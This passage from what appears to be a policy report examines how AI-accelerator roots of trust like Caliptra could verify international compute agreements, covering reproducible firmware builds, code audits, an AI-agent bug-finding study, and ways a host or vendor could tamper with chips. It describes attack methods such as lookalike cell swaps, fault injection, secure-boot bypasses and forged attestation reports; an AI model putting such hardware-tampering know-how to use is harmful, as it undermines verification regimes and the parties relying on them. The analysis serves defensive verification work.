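- The chip could prevent its processors from running code from any memory that is still writable. This blocks the simplest attacks, although an attacker may still be able to misuse the code that is already there.
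- The agreement could require regular cold boots, with a report just before each one. A cold boot removes anything an attacker has changed in memory, so the host would have to repeat the attack every time.
- Independent counters could reveal the effects. If the links carry more traffic than the firmware should allow, the inspector does not need to know how the host did it.

The first measure is the strongest, but it needs a new chip design. For accelerators already in datacenters, the parties would mostly depend on good firmware and independent counters.

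### Firmware that the inspector cannot read

Caliptra's source code is public, but accelerator vendors usually keep much of their own firmware secret. NVIDIA, for example, publishes reference values for its GPU firmware without publishing all of the source code. A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the file NVIDIA released, but not whether that file limits the links, counts operations correctly or contains a hidden command to turn off the limit.

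That is enough for a cloud customer who trusts NVIDIA, but whether it is enough for an inspector depends on which country the vendor is in. Her government can ask a vendor in its own country for the code, but if the vendor is in the host's country, she has little to rely on beyond the vendor's claims.

Caliptra 2.1 lets vendors encrypt the control processor's firmware. In the sequence that CHIPS Alliance gives, Caliptra checks the file against the manifest before the chip decrypts it, so the manifest holds the hash of the encrypted file. An inspector with the source code could not reproduce that hash without the encrypted file and the key. She would also have to confirm that the chip used the same key.

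Vendors might agree to let reviewers from both sides read the code in a secure room, on computers that never leave it. The host's reviewers would look for hidden access, and the inspector's would look for ways around the limits. Both teams would then need to compile the code themselves and check that its hash matches the one the chips report, since otherwise the vendor could show them one program and install another.

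## From published source code to the hash in the report

Anyone can download Caliptra's own source code, so reading it doesn't require a secure room. A compiler translates this Rust code into a file of machine instructions, which the chip loads and hashes. An inspector who has read the code and received a genuine report still doesn't know whether the hash in the report was computed from a file compiled from that code.

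A vendor could exploit that gap by adding a few lines to a private copy of the source code, signing the compiled result and telling the inspector to expect its hash. The report would be genuine, but the inspector would still believe that the chip was running the published code.

### Building the same file twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. The inspector can then compile the code and hash the file herself, so she no longer depends on the vendor for the reference value, which is the hash she expects to see in the report.

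Compilers do not always work this way. Some build tools write the date or a folder name into the finished file, so two people who compile identical code can get different files. The toy hash from the PCR example (multiply by 7, add the next number, keep the last two digits) shows the effect. Suppose a link program compiles to the numbers 4, 8 and 3, where 8 is the speed limit, and the compiler adds the day of the month to the end.

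- The vendor compiles it on the 3rd, which gives 4, 8, 3, 3 and a hash of 88.
- The inspector compiles the same code on the 4th, which gives 4, 8, 3, 4 and a hash of 89. She can't tell whether the vendor changed the program or just compiled it on another day.
- Both sides then set the compiler to write 0 instead of the date. Each gets a hash of 85, which becomes the reference value.
- If the vendor secretly raises the limit to 9 and compiles with the agreed settings, the hash is 34, and the inspector knows that something is wrong.

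The same problem occurs with real firmware. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification* describes a laptop firmware release in which the hash of the downloaded file begins with 00b63383 and the hash of the file built from source begins with c8beae48. Dasharo provides a tool that compares the two files to check whether the difference is harmless. Signatures often cause harmless differences, because only the holder of the private key can produce them.

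A doctored compiler could also insert hidden code without causing a hash mismatch. *Reproducible Coreboot*, from Reproducible Builds, compiles the open-source firmware coreboot twice under slightly different conditions and compares the results, but it uses the same compiler both times, so the same hidden code could be in both files. Two rival states should therefore obtain their compilers separately, ideally by building them from source with different older compilers.

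### What the Caliptra project publishes

The CHIPS Alliance project overview lists the released versions, their compatible combinations and the code repositories. It contains no reference hashes and nothing about reproducible builds, so an inspector should not assume that her build will match a vendor's file.

The project develops its code on GitHub, which has computed a hash for every file uploaded to a release since June 2025. According to GitHub's *Releases now expose digests for release assets* (2025), these hashes let people check that nobody has altered a download since it was published. They can't show which source code the uploader compiled. The inspector also couldn't compare them directly with the hashes in a chip's report, because GitHub uses a different algorithm (SHA-256) and hashes whole uploaded files.

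The firmware manifest's table of contents also has a field for a commit identifier, a string that the version-control program Git calculates from one saved state of the source code. The inspector can use it to fetch that state. But the vendor's build tool writes the identifier into the manifest, and the ROM has nothing to compare it with. Since the vendor's signature covers the table, the identifier proves only that the vendor claims to have compiled that commit.

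The claim is still useful because it identifies the code to compile and gives the inspector a signed statement to confront the vendor with if her hash doesn't match. Git usually uses SHA-1 hashes as identifiers, though, and researchers have made two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The parties should therefore compare hashes of the source files made with a stronger algorithm.

The chip also reports a hash of the manifest. The inspector can't reproduce this hash by compiling source code, because the manifest contains signatures, so she needs a copy of the signed manifest. She can hash that copy, check that the result matches the reported hash, and compare the program hashes in the manifest with those from her own build.

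Tying the ROM to its source code is harder. According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), the NCC Group report commissioned by Microsoft, the ROM hashes itself at start-up and stops if the result is wrong. If the result is right, the ROM discards it without adding it to any measurement. An altered ROM could skip this check or contain its own hash as the expected value, so the check can detect faults but not deliberate tampering. Only examining the silicon could show which ROM is in the chip.

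For the updatable firmware, the parties could avoid depending on the vendor's build:

1. They agree on a commit and a compiler version.
2. Each side compiles the FMC and the runtime firmware on its own machines.
3. They compare the files and remove the causes of any differences until the files are identical.
4. The vendor packages and signs the agreed files.
5. The parties add the hashes to the treaty's list.

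The ROM checks only signatures and hashes, not who ran the compiler. If the parties couldn't get identical files, they could compile the code once on a machine that both had examined. A state that joined the agreement later would have to trust the people who were present.

If chip makers use the reference code unmodified, as CHIPS Alliance intends, the same release should have the same program hashes on every vendor's chips, and the parties would have to do this only once per release.

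### Audits of the code

The inspector also needs to know whether the code contains flaws. NCC Group's review covered the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it between 16 August and 14 September 2023, and NCC Group checked the fixes in October. Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings:

| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
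| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational (no immediate threat) | 13 |

The Caliptra team fixed 25 of the findings and accepted the risk of one informational finding. One of the two high-severity findings was a timing flaw in the ROM that could have let a malicious chip around Caliptra make the ROM verify a clean firmware file and then run a malicious one. The other was in the code that keeps measurements for the rest of the chip, where a change to one record could affect operations that relied on another.

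The consultants praised the choice of Rust and found only one memory-corruption bug, which had low impact. Caliptra's firmware contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks. The consultants did not have time to read them all, so they concentrated on those an outsider could reach. The RTL was out of scope, although they looked briefly at the circuits for elliptic-curve signatures.

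Although the code was open, they had to use an older version of a specification that Caliptra follows, because the current draft was available only to members of the Trusted Computing Group. The code they read dates from August 2023, before the subsystem mode in version 2.0.

NCC Group followed the Open Compute Project's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which it had helped to design. According to NCC Group's *OCP SAFE how to*, a SAFE review has no pass or fail result and only assures customers that a reviewer examined the firmware in a standard way. IOActive (2026), a security firm that offers these reviews, gives the vendor a confidential full report and a signed short one for publication. The vendor decides whether anyone else sees the results, and according to Fox-IT, another security firm, nothing is published unless the vendor explicitly requests it.

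This suits companies that want to fix flaws before announcing them, but an inspector could not learn much from a missing report, because it could mean either that nobody reviewed the firmware or that the vendor disliked the result. An agreement that relied on SAFE would need to give both sides the full reports, and probably a say in choosing the reviewers.

In slides from 2025, CHIPS Alliance listed SAFE audits of the RTL, the ROM and the firmware, but gave no findings. The RTL audit matters most here because NCC Group's review did not cover the RTL.

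Formal verification could provide stronger evidence. Engineers write a precise mathematical statement of what the code should do, then use software to prove that the code does it in every case. The index of Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* includes proofs for elliptic-curve cryptography, a small part of the design. Researchers have also verified a separate implementation of DICE measured boot, called DICE*, so proofs of this kind of code are feasible. But a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, so a missing permission check could go unnoticed if nobody had stated who should have permission.

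### The MJOLNIR study

Many of Caliptra's known flaws are of that kind. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) found this by using AI agents to search for bugs in Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which is open-source firmware for the separate root-of-trust chips that check a server's other components.

Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, which co-founded Caliptra. Lundin now lists Caliptra as his affiliation. CHIPS Alliance hosts the tool's code, and maintainers of the three projects judged whether the tool's findings were real. The team therefore knew the code well, but it was also assessing its own tool on projects it had close ties to.

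The tool, MJOLNIR, gives every agent a description of the project's security assumptions, at most 90 lines long, and then works in stages:

1. One agent studies the project and summarises how it works, including deliberate oddities that look like mistakes. OpenTitan, for instance, checks some values twice in case an attacker disrupts the chip at the moment of the first check.
2. Other agents each read one source file and list possible bugs.
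3. An agent merges the duplicates.
4. A reviewer agent with instructions to be sceptical tries to reject each remaining finding.
5. Another agent writes a test that triggers the bug in the project's own test tools, without changing the code under test.
6. The reviewer agent examines the test and its output.

To see how much MJOLNIR misses, the researchers gathered 34 known security-relevant bugs from version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's core firmware, released in March 2026. Maintainers fixed all of them in April or later, after the training cutoffs of the two Google models in this test. The researchers compared MJOLNIR with a single agent that used the same model without the pipeline, and ran that agent in four ways to find its best result.

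| Type of bug | Number | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a public security advisory | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Hardening, such as failing to erase a secret after use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 10 | 17 |
| Best single agent, for comparison | 34 | 7 | 12 |

Even the better model missed half of the bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents that read the files noticed 18 bugs, but the reviewer agent wrongly dismissed eight of them. If a state ran such a tool and it found no bugs, that would be weak evidence that the code was safe.

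Fifteen of the 34 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change after it was checked but before it was used. Rust's memory protections do not prevent such errors. Five concerned the procedure for unlocking a finished chip for debugging, which an inspector would want to be especially reliable.

Some bugs would have affected a treaty's reports. In version 2.1.0, the ROM's security measurements did not include whether the chip was in subsystem mode, so an inspector could not have used them to confirm which of the two boot arrangements the chip used. Another bug made Caliptra record a measurement supplied by another part of the chip instead of the one it had verified itself. Maintainers have fixed both bugs in the source code.

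**New bugs.** Maintainers confirmed 64 of the tool's findings as security-relevant bugs that they had not known about:

| Project | Code examined | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | Runtime firmware | 37 |
| Caliptra | Control processor's ROM and communication code | 9 |
| Caliptra | Code that derives identities for other parts of the chip | 0 |
| OpenTitan | Firmware | 3 |
| OpenTitan | RTL | 5 |
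| OpenPRoT | Firmware services | 10 |

The figure of 37 comes from nine scans with three models, and the researchers did not remove repeats, so one bug may appear several times. However, the maintainers examined only 12 of about 68 findings from the Gemini 4 Argon scans, so the rest may include other real bugs.

MacDonald and colleagues counted a bug if the code failed to enforce a security goal or lacked a required safeguard. They did not require a demonstrated attack on a deployed chip, and they ran the tests only in simulation or on ordinary computers. Their definition includes bugs that only stop Caliptra from working and missing safeguards that matter only to someone with laboratory equipment, so not all 64 findings would help someone cheat an inspector. They withheld identifying details until the projects could fix the bugs.

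The maintainers often disagreed about which findings were real. More than one maintainer judged each of 56 findings from the runtime firmware, including some from the simpler tools, and their verdicts agreed only 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. One reviewer put more weight on whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself and rejected 32 of the 56, while the main reviewer rejected 15. The researchers settled the disputed cases by rechecking the code, and mostly sided with the reviewer who had called the finding real.

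Two states would probably disagree much more, since each would have reasons to play down some bugs. An agreement should define in advance which kinds of bug require removing firmware from the permitted list.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

A vendor can correct a flaw in the runtime firmware or the FMC with a signed update, but a fix to the ROM or the RTL helps only chips made afterward.

| Part of Caliptra | Examined by | Repair on existing chips |
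|---|---|---|
| Runtime firmware | Kisliakov and colleagues; MacDonald and colleagues | New signed version, without a restart |
| FMC | Kisliakov and colleagues; MacDonald and colleagues | New signed version and a cold boot |
| ROM | Kisliakov and colleagues; MacDonald and colleagues | None |
| RTL | Kisliakov and colleagues, briefly and in part | None |

This has already caused problems in other devices. In 2018 hackers released an attack on the Nintendo Switch that Nintendo could not patch on consoles already sold, and in 2019 a similar flaw in the ROM of Apple devices became public.

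Eight of the 34 known Caliptra bugs are in ROM code, judging by their titles. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists a ninth in *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), which affects ROM versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 in subsystem mode. It lets an attacker bypass signed boot and run altered firmware while the chip's reports still show the hash of the file that Caliptra verified.

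Under a treaty, that would defeat both mechanisms at once, and the inspector would see nothing unusual. The 2023 review had found a flaw of the same general type in the ROM, where firmware could change after it was checked and before it was used. The designers therefore knew of the danger, but it still got into later code.

To exploit the newer flaw, an attacker must already control the control processor's firmware, which the vendor can patch. Keeping that firmware up to date would block the known route to the ROM flaw. OSV does not record whether any manufactured chip contains an affected ROM.

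The inspector's list of permitted firmware might have to differ between ROM versions, because some firmware could avoid a faulty ROM function and some could not. If a ROM flaw were serious and had no workaround, the parties would have to replace the chips or stop relying on their reports.

It would be better to find such flaws before manufacture. The parties could agree to give both governments a fixed period, perhaps six months, to study each ROM and RTL release before vendors send the design to a factory. Vendors would object to the delay because accelerators lose value quickly, but the governments could review Caliptra's code while engineers were still designing the rest of the chip.

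### Who benefits from open code

Both governments can look for flaws in published code, but either could find one and keep it secret. The host could use it to run forbidden firmware while reporting a permitted hash, and the inspector's government could use it to access the host's model weights.

Searching for flaws is cheap. One MJOLNIR scan of the runtime firmware cost between $7.62 and $180.03, depending on the model. Five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 25 distinct issues, but 16 of them appeared in only one scan. If the host and the inspector each ran a single scan, each would probably find something the other missed.

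Public fixes are also a hazard, because they reveal flaws in chips that haven't been updated. The researchers collected their 34 bugs by reading through 295 code changes, and only five of the bugs had a public security advisory. An inspector who followed only the advisories would have missed 29 flaws that anyone could find in the project's history. The danger lasts until every chip has the new version if the bug is in firmware, or until the chips are retired if it is in the ROM.

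Keeping the code secret would not remove these risks. The vendor and its government could still read it, and a host with thousands of chips could extract the firmware and study its machine instructions, though more slowly. The party on the opposite side from the vendor would usually have the least access, and it has the most reason to worry about hidden code. Inspectors are already in this position with accelerator vendors that keep their firmware secret.

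Openness helps a treaty more than it hurts, most clearly for firmware that the vendor can patch. A secret flaw in such firmware loses its value to an attacker once somebody else reports it, and public code attracts more people who might report one. The case for openness is weaker for the ROM and the RTL, because a flaw found after manufacture stays useful even if everyone knows about it. That case depends on both sides having searched seriously while the design could still change.

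The parties could promise to disclose any flaw they found, but nobody can prove that a government isn't hiding one. Some would disclose anyway, because they use the same chips and a rival might find the same flaw. A treaty body could also pay for its own search. At $180 each, 500 scans would cost $90,000 per release, far less than the price of a large cluster. The maintainers' disagreements suggest that it would be harder to find enough people to judge the results whom both sides would believe.

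## Whether the manufactured chip matches the published design

Studying Caliptra's RTL would give two governments no evidence about the accelerators in the host's datacenter, even if they agreed that the RTL had no flaws. The circuits that check signatures and store keys are part of the silicon, and no hash in a report covers them. A chip with altered circuits could therefore return the same report as an unaltered one, which is why the fifth condition for relying on Caliptra was that the manufactured chip matches the published design.

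### From source code to silicon

RTL describes what a circuit should do, but a factory needs the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, often at several companies:

| Step | What it produces | Who usually does it | How someone could alter the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A list of logic cells (small ready-made circuits that each do one simple operation) and their connections | The vendor, with commercial design software | Add or swap cells |
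| Layout | A file with the shapes on every layer of the chip | The vendor or a contractor | Add circuits in empty space |
| Mask making | A stencil for each layer | The factory or a mask maker | Edit the layout file first |
| Manufacture | Wafers carrying many copies of the chip | The factory | Change the chemistry of some transistors |
| Packaging and testing | Finished chips with some fuses burned | The factory or a packaging company | Copy secrets, or substitute another chip |

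CHIPS Alliance publishes the code used as input to the first step of producing the chip. The chip maker is responsible for the later steps and for the analogue circuits, which include the sensors that detect tampering with the chip's voltage or temperature.

An inspector can check firmware by compiling the source code herself and comparing hashes, but she has no equivalent check for silicon. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered rerunning the design software to see whether it gives the same layout. They warned that the software may give a different result each time, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The alternative, which they list as an open research problem, is to work backwards, confirming that the chip matches the layout file and then that the layout file matches the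 source code.

Chip designers routinely do part of the second check with software that proves that a list of cells computes the same function as the RTL. An inspector could run this software on the Caliptra block if the vendor gave her the list.

An inspector would also need to see how Caliptra is connected. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy. A vendor could include a perfect copy of Caliptra and let it authorise every piece of firmware, but wire the link processor to start whether or not Caliptra has set the "go" bit. Comparing only the Caliptra block with its source code would not reveal this.

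### The rule against modification

CHIPS Alliance intends chip makers to adopt its code "as-is, without modification", but the code doesn't describe a complete block. According to its hardware specification, CHIPS Alliance leaves at least three things for each chip maker to supply or choose:

- **Memories.** The memories of Caliptra's processor sit outside the standard block so that chip makers can adapt them to each manufacturing process. One of them holds the firmware while it runs. A doctored memory could accept the firmware that Caliptra had checked and give the processor something else.
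- **Random numbers.** Besides supplying the noise source, the chip maker can leave out Caliptra's own generator and use one from elsewhere on the chip.
- **Debug values.** The chip maker can set the dummy secrets that replace the real ones in debug mode.

These choices are legitimate, so two vendors' Caliptra blocks will differ even if neither has edited the published code. An inspector therefore needs a separate reference for each chip model.

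A buyer mostly has to trust a vendor's claim that it followed the rule, because Caliptra's security reviews have examined code, not finished chips.

A trademark could help enforce the rule. Its owner can license the name only to companies that use the code unmodified, and can sue a company that breaks the terms. But the owner would need evidence that the code had been changed, and it can't see inside the chip any better than a customer can. A vendor whose government had ordered it to alter the chip would also be unlikely to fear a trademark claim.

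### What an electron microscope can find

A scanning electron microscope can show individual transistors, but only at an exposed surface. The transistors lie beneath many layers of wiring, so a laboratory has to grind or etch down to them, which destroys the chip.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a manufactured chip can be checked against its layout file. They took four chips, made with processes from 90 nanometres (nm) down to 28 nm, and removed the silicon from the back. They photographed the bottom layer, and their software compared each logic cell with the layout file. One team couldn't alter the finished chips, so it changed the layout files instead, as All About Circuits reported. It made ten changes per chip, some by adding a cell and some by replacing one, and another team had to find them.

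| Process | Area photographed | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time at the microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.1 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.8 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.1 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1.0 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, which is impressive, and a person could check the 517 false alarms by eye. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. They thought better microscopes and software would improve detection.

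In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same photographs to test whether that was true. They looked at the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to reduce noise. Their method found all the changes the first team had made.

But that team picked its replacement cells at random, while a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in all four cell libraries. Three libraries had at least one pair with identical patterns of dots, and the 28 nm library had five. Most of the closest pairs were logical opposites. For example, one cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and the similar-looking cell outputs 1 when they are the same.

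Swapping two such cells can reverse a decision. Dorschel and colleagues worked out the effect on the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, but did not manufacture the altered design. Two swaps in the 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privilege. An attacker could then get around signed boot or read secret keys. Caliptra also relies on a small processor whose privilege checks consist of ordinary logic cells.

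The vendor can counter such substitutions before manufacture by configuring its design software to avoid any cell that has a lookalike. For the 28 nm design, this meant avoiding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. An agreement could require every vendor whose chips it covers to take this precaution.

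Neither team could see changes in doping, the chemical treatment that determines how a transistor behaves. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that examining a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

Both teams also assumed that the vendor was honest and that any tampering would happen later, at the factory or by someone who intercepted the files. Their methods compare the chip with the vendor's layout file, so if the vendor had hidden a circuit in that file, every cell would still match. An inspector can reasonably make this assumption if the vendor is based in her own country, but not if it answers to the host's government. In that case she would need to trace the layout back to the public RTL, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

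### The gap between 28 nm and current accelerators

Factories began mass-producing 28 nm chips more than a decade ago, while current AI accelerators use processes that manufacturers label 5 nm or smaller. Dorschel and colleagues found that cells looked more alike at 28 nm than on the three older processes, and predicted that the trend would continue.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nm, closer to the processes that matter here. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to make chip layouts hard to tamper with, while three attackers looked for ways to insert hidden circuits. Even the most heavily optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. This indicates that finer processes still leave room for tampering, but the contest took place before manufacture, so it did not test whether an inspector could find hidden circuits in a finished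 chip.

Imaging the chip is also slow. Suppose the microscope needs one pixel per nanometre to show the details of an advanced chip, and spends two microseconds on each pixel. One layer of a square millimetre has 10¹² pixels, so photographing it would take two million seconds, or 23 days. One layer of a complete 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take about 50 years.

A laboratory can shorten the scan by running many microscopes, or many beams in one microscope. Baker and colleagues also suggest destroying a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning all the layers at once. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so examining one design this way could destroy 100 chips.

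The inspector could also scan only the parts that matter most. Caliptra occupies less than a square millimetre, so scanning its bottom layer alone would take one microscope about three weeks. She would also have to scan the wires leading out of Caliptra, the control processor and the circuits that act on the go bit, each of which has several layers.

The ROM would be a good place to start. Caliptra's ROM holds 96 KiB, or 786,432 bits, and in many ROMs each bit is the presence or absence of a connection that is visible under a microscope. The inspector could read the bits and compare them with the ROM compiled from public code. This would reveal whether the factory had installed the fake ROM or a doctored one. If the vendor gave her the code for the control processor's ROM, which reports its own hash to Caliptra, she could check that ROM the same way.

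### Inspection without destroying the chip

If inspectors could examine AI chips without damaging them, they could check every one. X-rays pass through silicon and can show the transistors, but the sharpest images need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. *BeST (2026)* reports an experiment at a synchrotron in Hamburg that imaged part of a 40 nm microcontroller in three dimensions with a resolution element of 8.8 nm, but only after the experimenters had thinned the chip from the back.

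Laboratory X-ray machines are much slower and less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector (2026)* reports scanning about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, down from about 240 hours with the previous detector. If Caliptra and its wiring filled one square millimetre to a depth of 10 micrometres, one machine would need more than nine years to scan it at that speed. The image quality suggested that two hours per scan could have been enough, which would reduce the total to almost two years. Both estimates assume a resolution meant for much coarser circuits.

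Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths just beyond the visible range, so infrared light offers a quick but blurry view of a chip's circuits. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, shone infrared LEDs at the back of chips already mounted on circuit boards, and photographed the circuits inside. Each pixel covered one to two micrometres, while a logic cell on a 28 nm chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The photographs therefore show memories, converters and areas of logic, but not single cells.

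Infrared imaging could still be useful when the two sides enrol the accelerators. Caliptra's processor has two memories of 256 KiB each, and Huang estimates that even on processes below 10 nm an infrared image can determine a memory's size to within a few rows or columns. Inspectors could check that each chip had the expected blocks in the expected places without sending it to a laboratory and risking a swap on the way. To expose the back of the silicon, staff would have to remove at least the heat sink and, on some packages, a metal lid.

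Huang proposes pairing the photographs with a self-test built into the chip. An altered circuit could fake the correct answers to a simple test, but the test can mix in so much of the chip's normal activity that faking it would require enough extra circuitry to show up in the photographs. Caliptra as published has no such test, and adding one would require changes to its RTL.

### How many chips to destroy

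Since detailed inspection destroys a chip, the inspector can examine only a sample. If a share *s* of the chips is altered and she picks *n* at random, the chance that she picks no altered chip is about (1 − *s*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, she needs *n* to be large enough that (1 − *s*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

The table shows how many accelerators she needs to sample from a cluster of 50,000, assuming that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines and that an accelerator costs $30,000.

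| Altered chips | Share of the cluster | Chips she must destroy | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 14 | $420,000 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 500 | 1% | About 300 | $9 million |
| 50 | 0.1% | About 2,900 | $87 million |
| 5 | 0.01% | About 22,500 | $675 million |

How much this protects each side depends on the purpose of the alteration. A host that wants to train a forbidden model needs thousands of altered accelerators. In the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators needed 58 days to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, while 500 would need more than three years. A sample of 14 would probably expose a host that had altered 10,000 accelerators, and a sample of 300 would make altering even 500 risky.

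The host is in a weaker position if the vendor is in the inspector's country and wants to spy. A single server with eight accelerators may hold a complete copy of a model, so a handful of altered chips in the right servers could leak its weights. If five chips were altered, the host would have to destroy almost half its cluster for a good chance of finding at least one of them.

Altering only a few chips requires at least some extra masks, because a mask prints the same pattern on every chip. Masks for advanced processes are expensive, though a state might well pay for them. Altering every chip of a model costs the least per chip, but destructively examining a single chip would then be enough to reveal the change.

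The sampling calculation holds only if the laboratory can recognise the alteration. If a swapped cell looks exactly like the original, no photograph will show the swap, so destroying 300 chips is no better than destroying one. Removing lookalike cells from the design therefore helps more than enlarging the sample.

The inspector should choose from accelerators that are already installed, because a vendor who knew which chips she would examine could make sure those chips matched the published design. Just before the staff remove a chip, she can request a report from it and check that the report traces back to the identity recorded at enrolment. This makes it harder for the host to hand her a different chip. Staff from both sides would then have to stay with the chip until the laboratory opens it.

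Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated layout files, limited access and a record of every change as baseline controls at the factory, with inspection added to these. Baker and colleagues also suggest overseeing manufacture directly. Under a treaty, both sides could hash the agreed layout file and watch the mask maker confirm that it had received the same one. This would reduce the number of people who could change the design unseen, but it would not catch a change made later in the process.

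### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. An inspector can measure a sealed container's radiation to check whether it holds a nuclear warhead, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design, so the host wants a device that shows only "yes" or "no". The inspector worries that the device will always show "yes", and the host worries that it will leak the measurement.

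The United Kingdom and Norway began work on such a device, called an information barrier, in 2007. It analysed gamma rays from a container and reported the result with a coloured light. Scientists from both countries designed it jointly so that neither side depended on a design it didn't understand, and they kept the electronics simple and cheap.

If the devices are cheap, the two sides can build many identical copies, then randomly choose some for the inspection and others for each side to take home and dismantle. Neither side knows beforehand which copies will be dismantled, so tampering with even a few risks detection, and the risk grows with the number altered.

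Researchers at Princeton University took the preference for simple electronics further and built a measuring device around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II computer. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later, and old chips are available from many sellers.

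Caliptra shares some of these features, since its design is open to both sides and it is tiny compared with the accelerator around it. But it has up to seven million transistors, about 2,000 times as many as the 6502, and there are no vintage AI accelerators to buy. Each accelerator the two sides dismantle costs as much as a car, and the factory that made it may belong to one of them or to an ally.

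The nuclear approach would suit a separate monitoring chip better. Such a chip wouldn't need an advanced process, so the parties could design it together, have it made at 65 nm or 90 nm, where inspection works best, and dismantle hundreds of copies. But a separate chip can observe only what passes outside the accelerator, and the host has access to its wires.

### Years alone with the chip

Even if every chip matches the published design when it leaves the factory, the host then has it for years, with its own laboratories and nobody watching most of the time. Scher and Thiergart (2024) caution in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

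CHIPS Alliance's threat model leaves out attacks that open the package, but it includes two other kinds:

- **Fault injection.** The attacker disturbs the chip for an instant, for example by dropping its supply voltage, so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value.
- **Side-channel analysis.** The attacker records the chip's power use or radio emissions while it works with a secret, and infers the secret from small variations.

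CHIPS Alliance lists countermeasures against physical attacks only as a "strong recommendation". They include making critical decisions twice, checking fuse values for errors before using them, and monitoring the chip's voltage and temperature. Some of these depend on the layout and the analogue circuits, so two chips with identical Caliptra RTL may differ greatly in how well they resist attack. In its threat table, CHIPS Alliance assumes that someone with good but not expert skills could try to disturb the checks on the signing keys and the version counter.

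A well-timed fault could make the ROM accept firmware with an invalid signature. Caliptra would normally still measure that firmware, so the inspector would see an unknown hash if she asked for a report while it was running. Between reports, however, signed boot is the only limit on what the host can run. For example, the host could force the chips to start forbidden firmware in March, train for ten weeks, and power-cycle them before the June report.

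The host would have to do this on every chip at every cold boot. A method that works once in a thousand attempts in a laboratory is useful for extracting a secret from one chip, but it is a poor way to start 10,000 accelerators. A host that found a reliable method could build the equipment into its own servers, so inspectors should examine the servers' power supplies and circuit boards as well as the accelerators.

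In 2025, an academic team reported that it could recover a private key from Caliptra's ML-DSA circuit using about 10,000 recordings of the circuit's power use. The usual countermeasure is masking, which splits each secret into random pieces so that no single measurement depends on the whole secret. The attack is another reason for the inspector to require both the ECDSA and the ML-DSA signature on a chip's certificates.

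Physical attacks have also defeated attestation in processors that companies already sell. In 2021, researchers in Berlin used voltage faults to take over the security processor in AMD's server chips and obtain the secrets used to derive its attestation keys. In 2025, several academic teams attached inexpensive devices to the memory wires of Intel and AMD servers, and some of them extracted attestation keys and forged reports. Intel and AMD had excluded such attacks from the threats their designs were meant to stop, as CHIPS Alliance does for attacks on Caliptra that open the chip package.

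The attack on memory wires wouldn't work directly on Caliptra, which keeps its private keys inside the chip. But it does affect the main processor's report, which an inspector would need to learn which program was using the accelerator. The AMD attack is the closer parallel, since its target was also a small root of trust inside a larger chip.

If the host opens the package, it can try to read the fuses or probe the wires. Each chip has unique secrets, so the keys from one chip can forge only that chip's reports. With those keys, the host could run forbidden firmware on the accelerator while an ordinary server forged its reports, or fake its location, as Scher and Thiergart warn. To do this with 10,000 accelerators, the host would have to open 10,000 packages and keep every accelerator working.

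The host's work is easier if the vendor uses the same obfuscation key in every chip of a model. The host can sacrifice a few chips to learn the key, and then only needs to read the fuses of the others. An agreement should therefore require a different key for each chip, which CHIPS Alliance already prefers.

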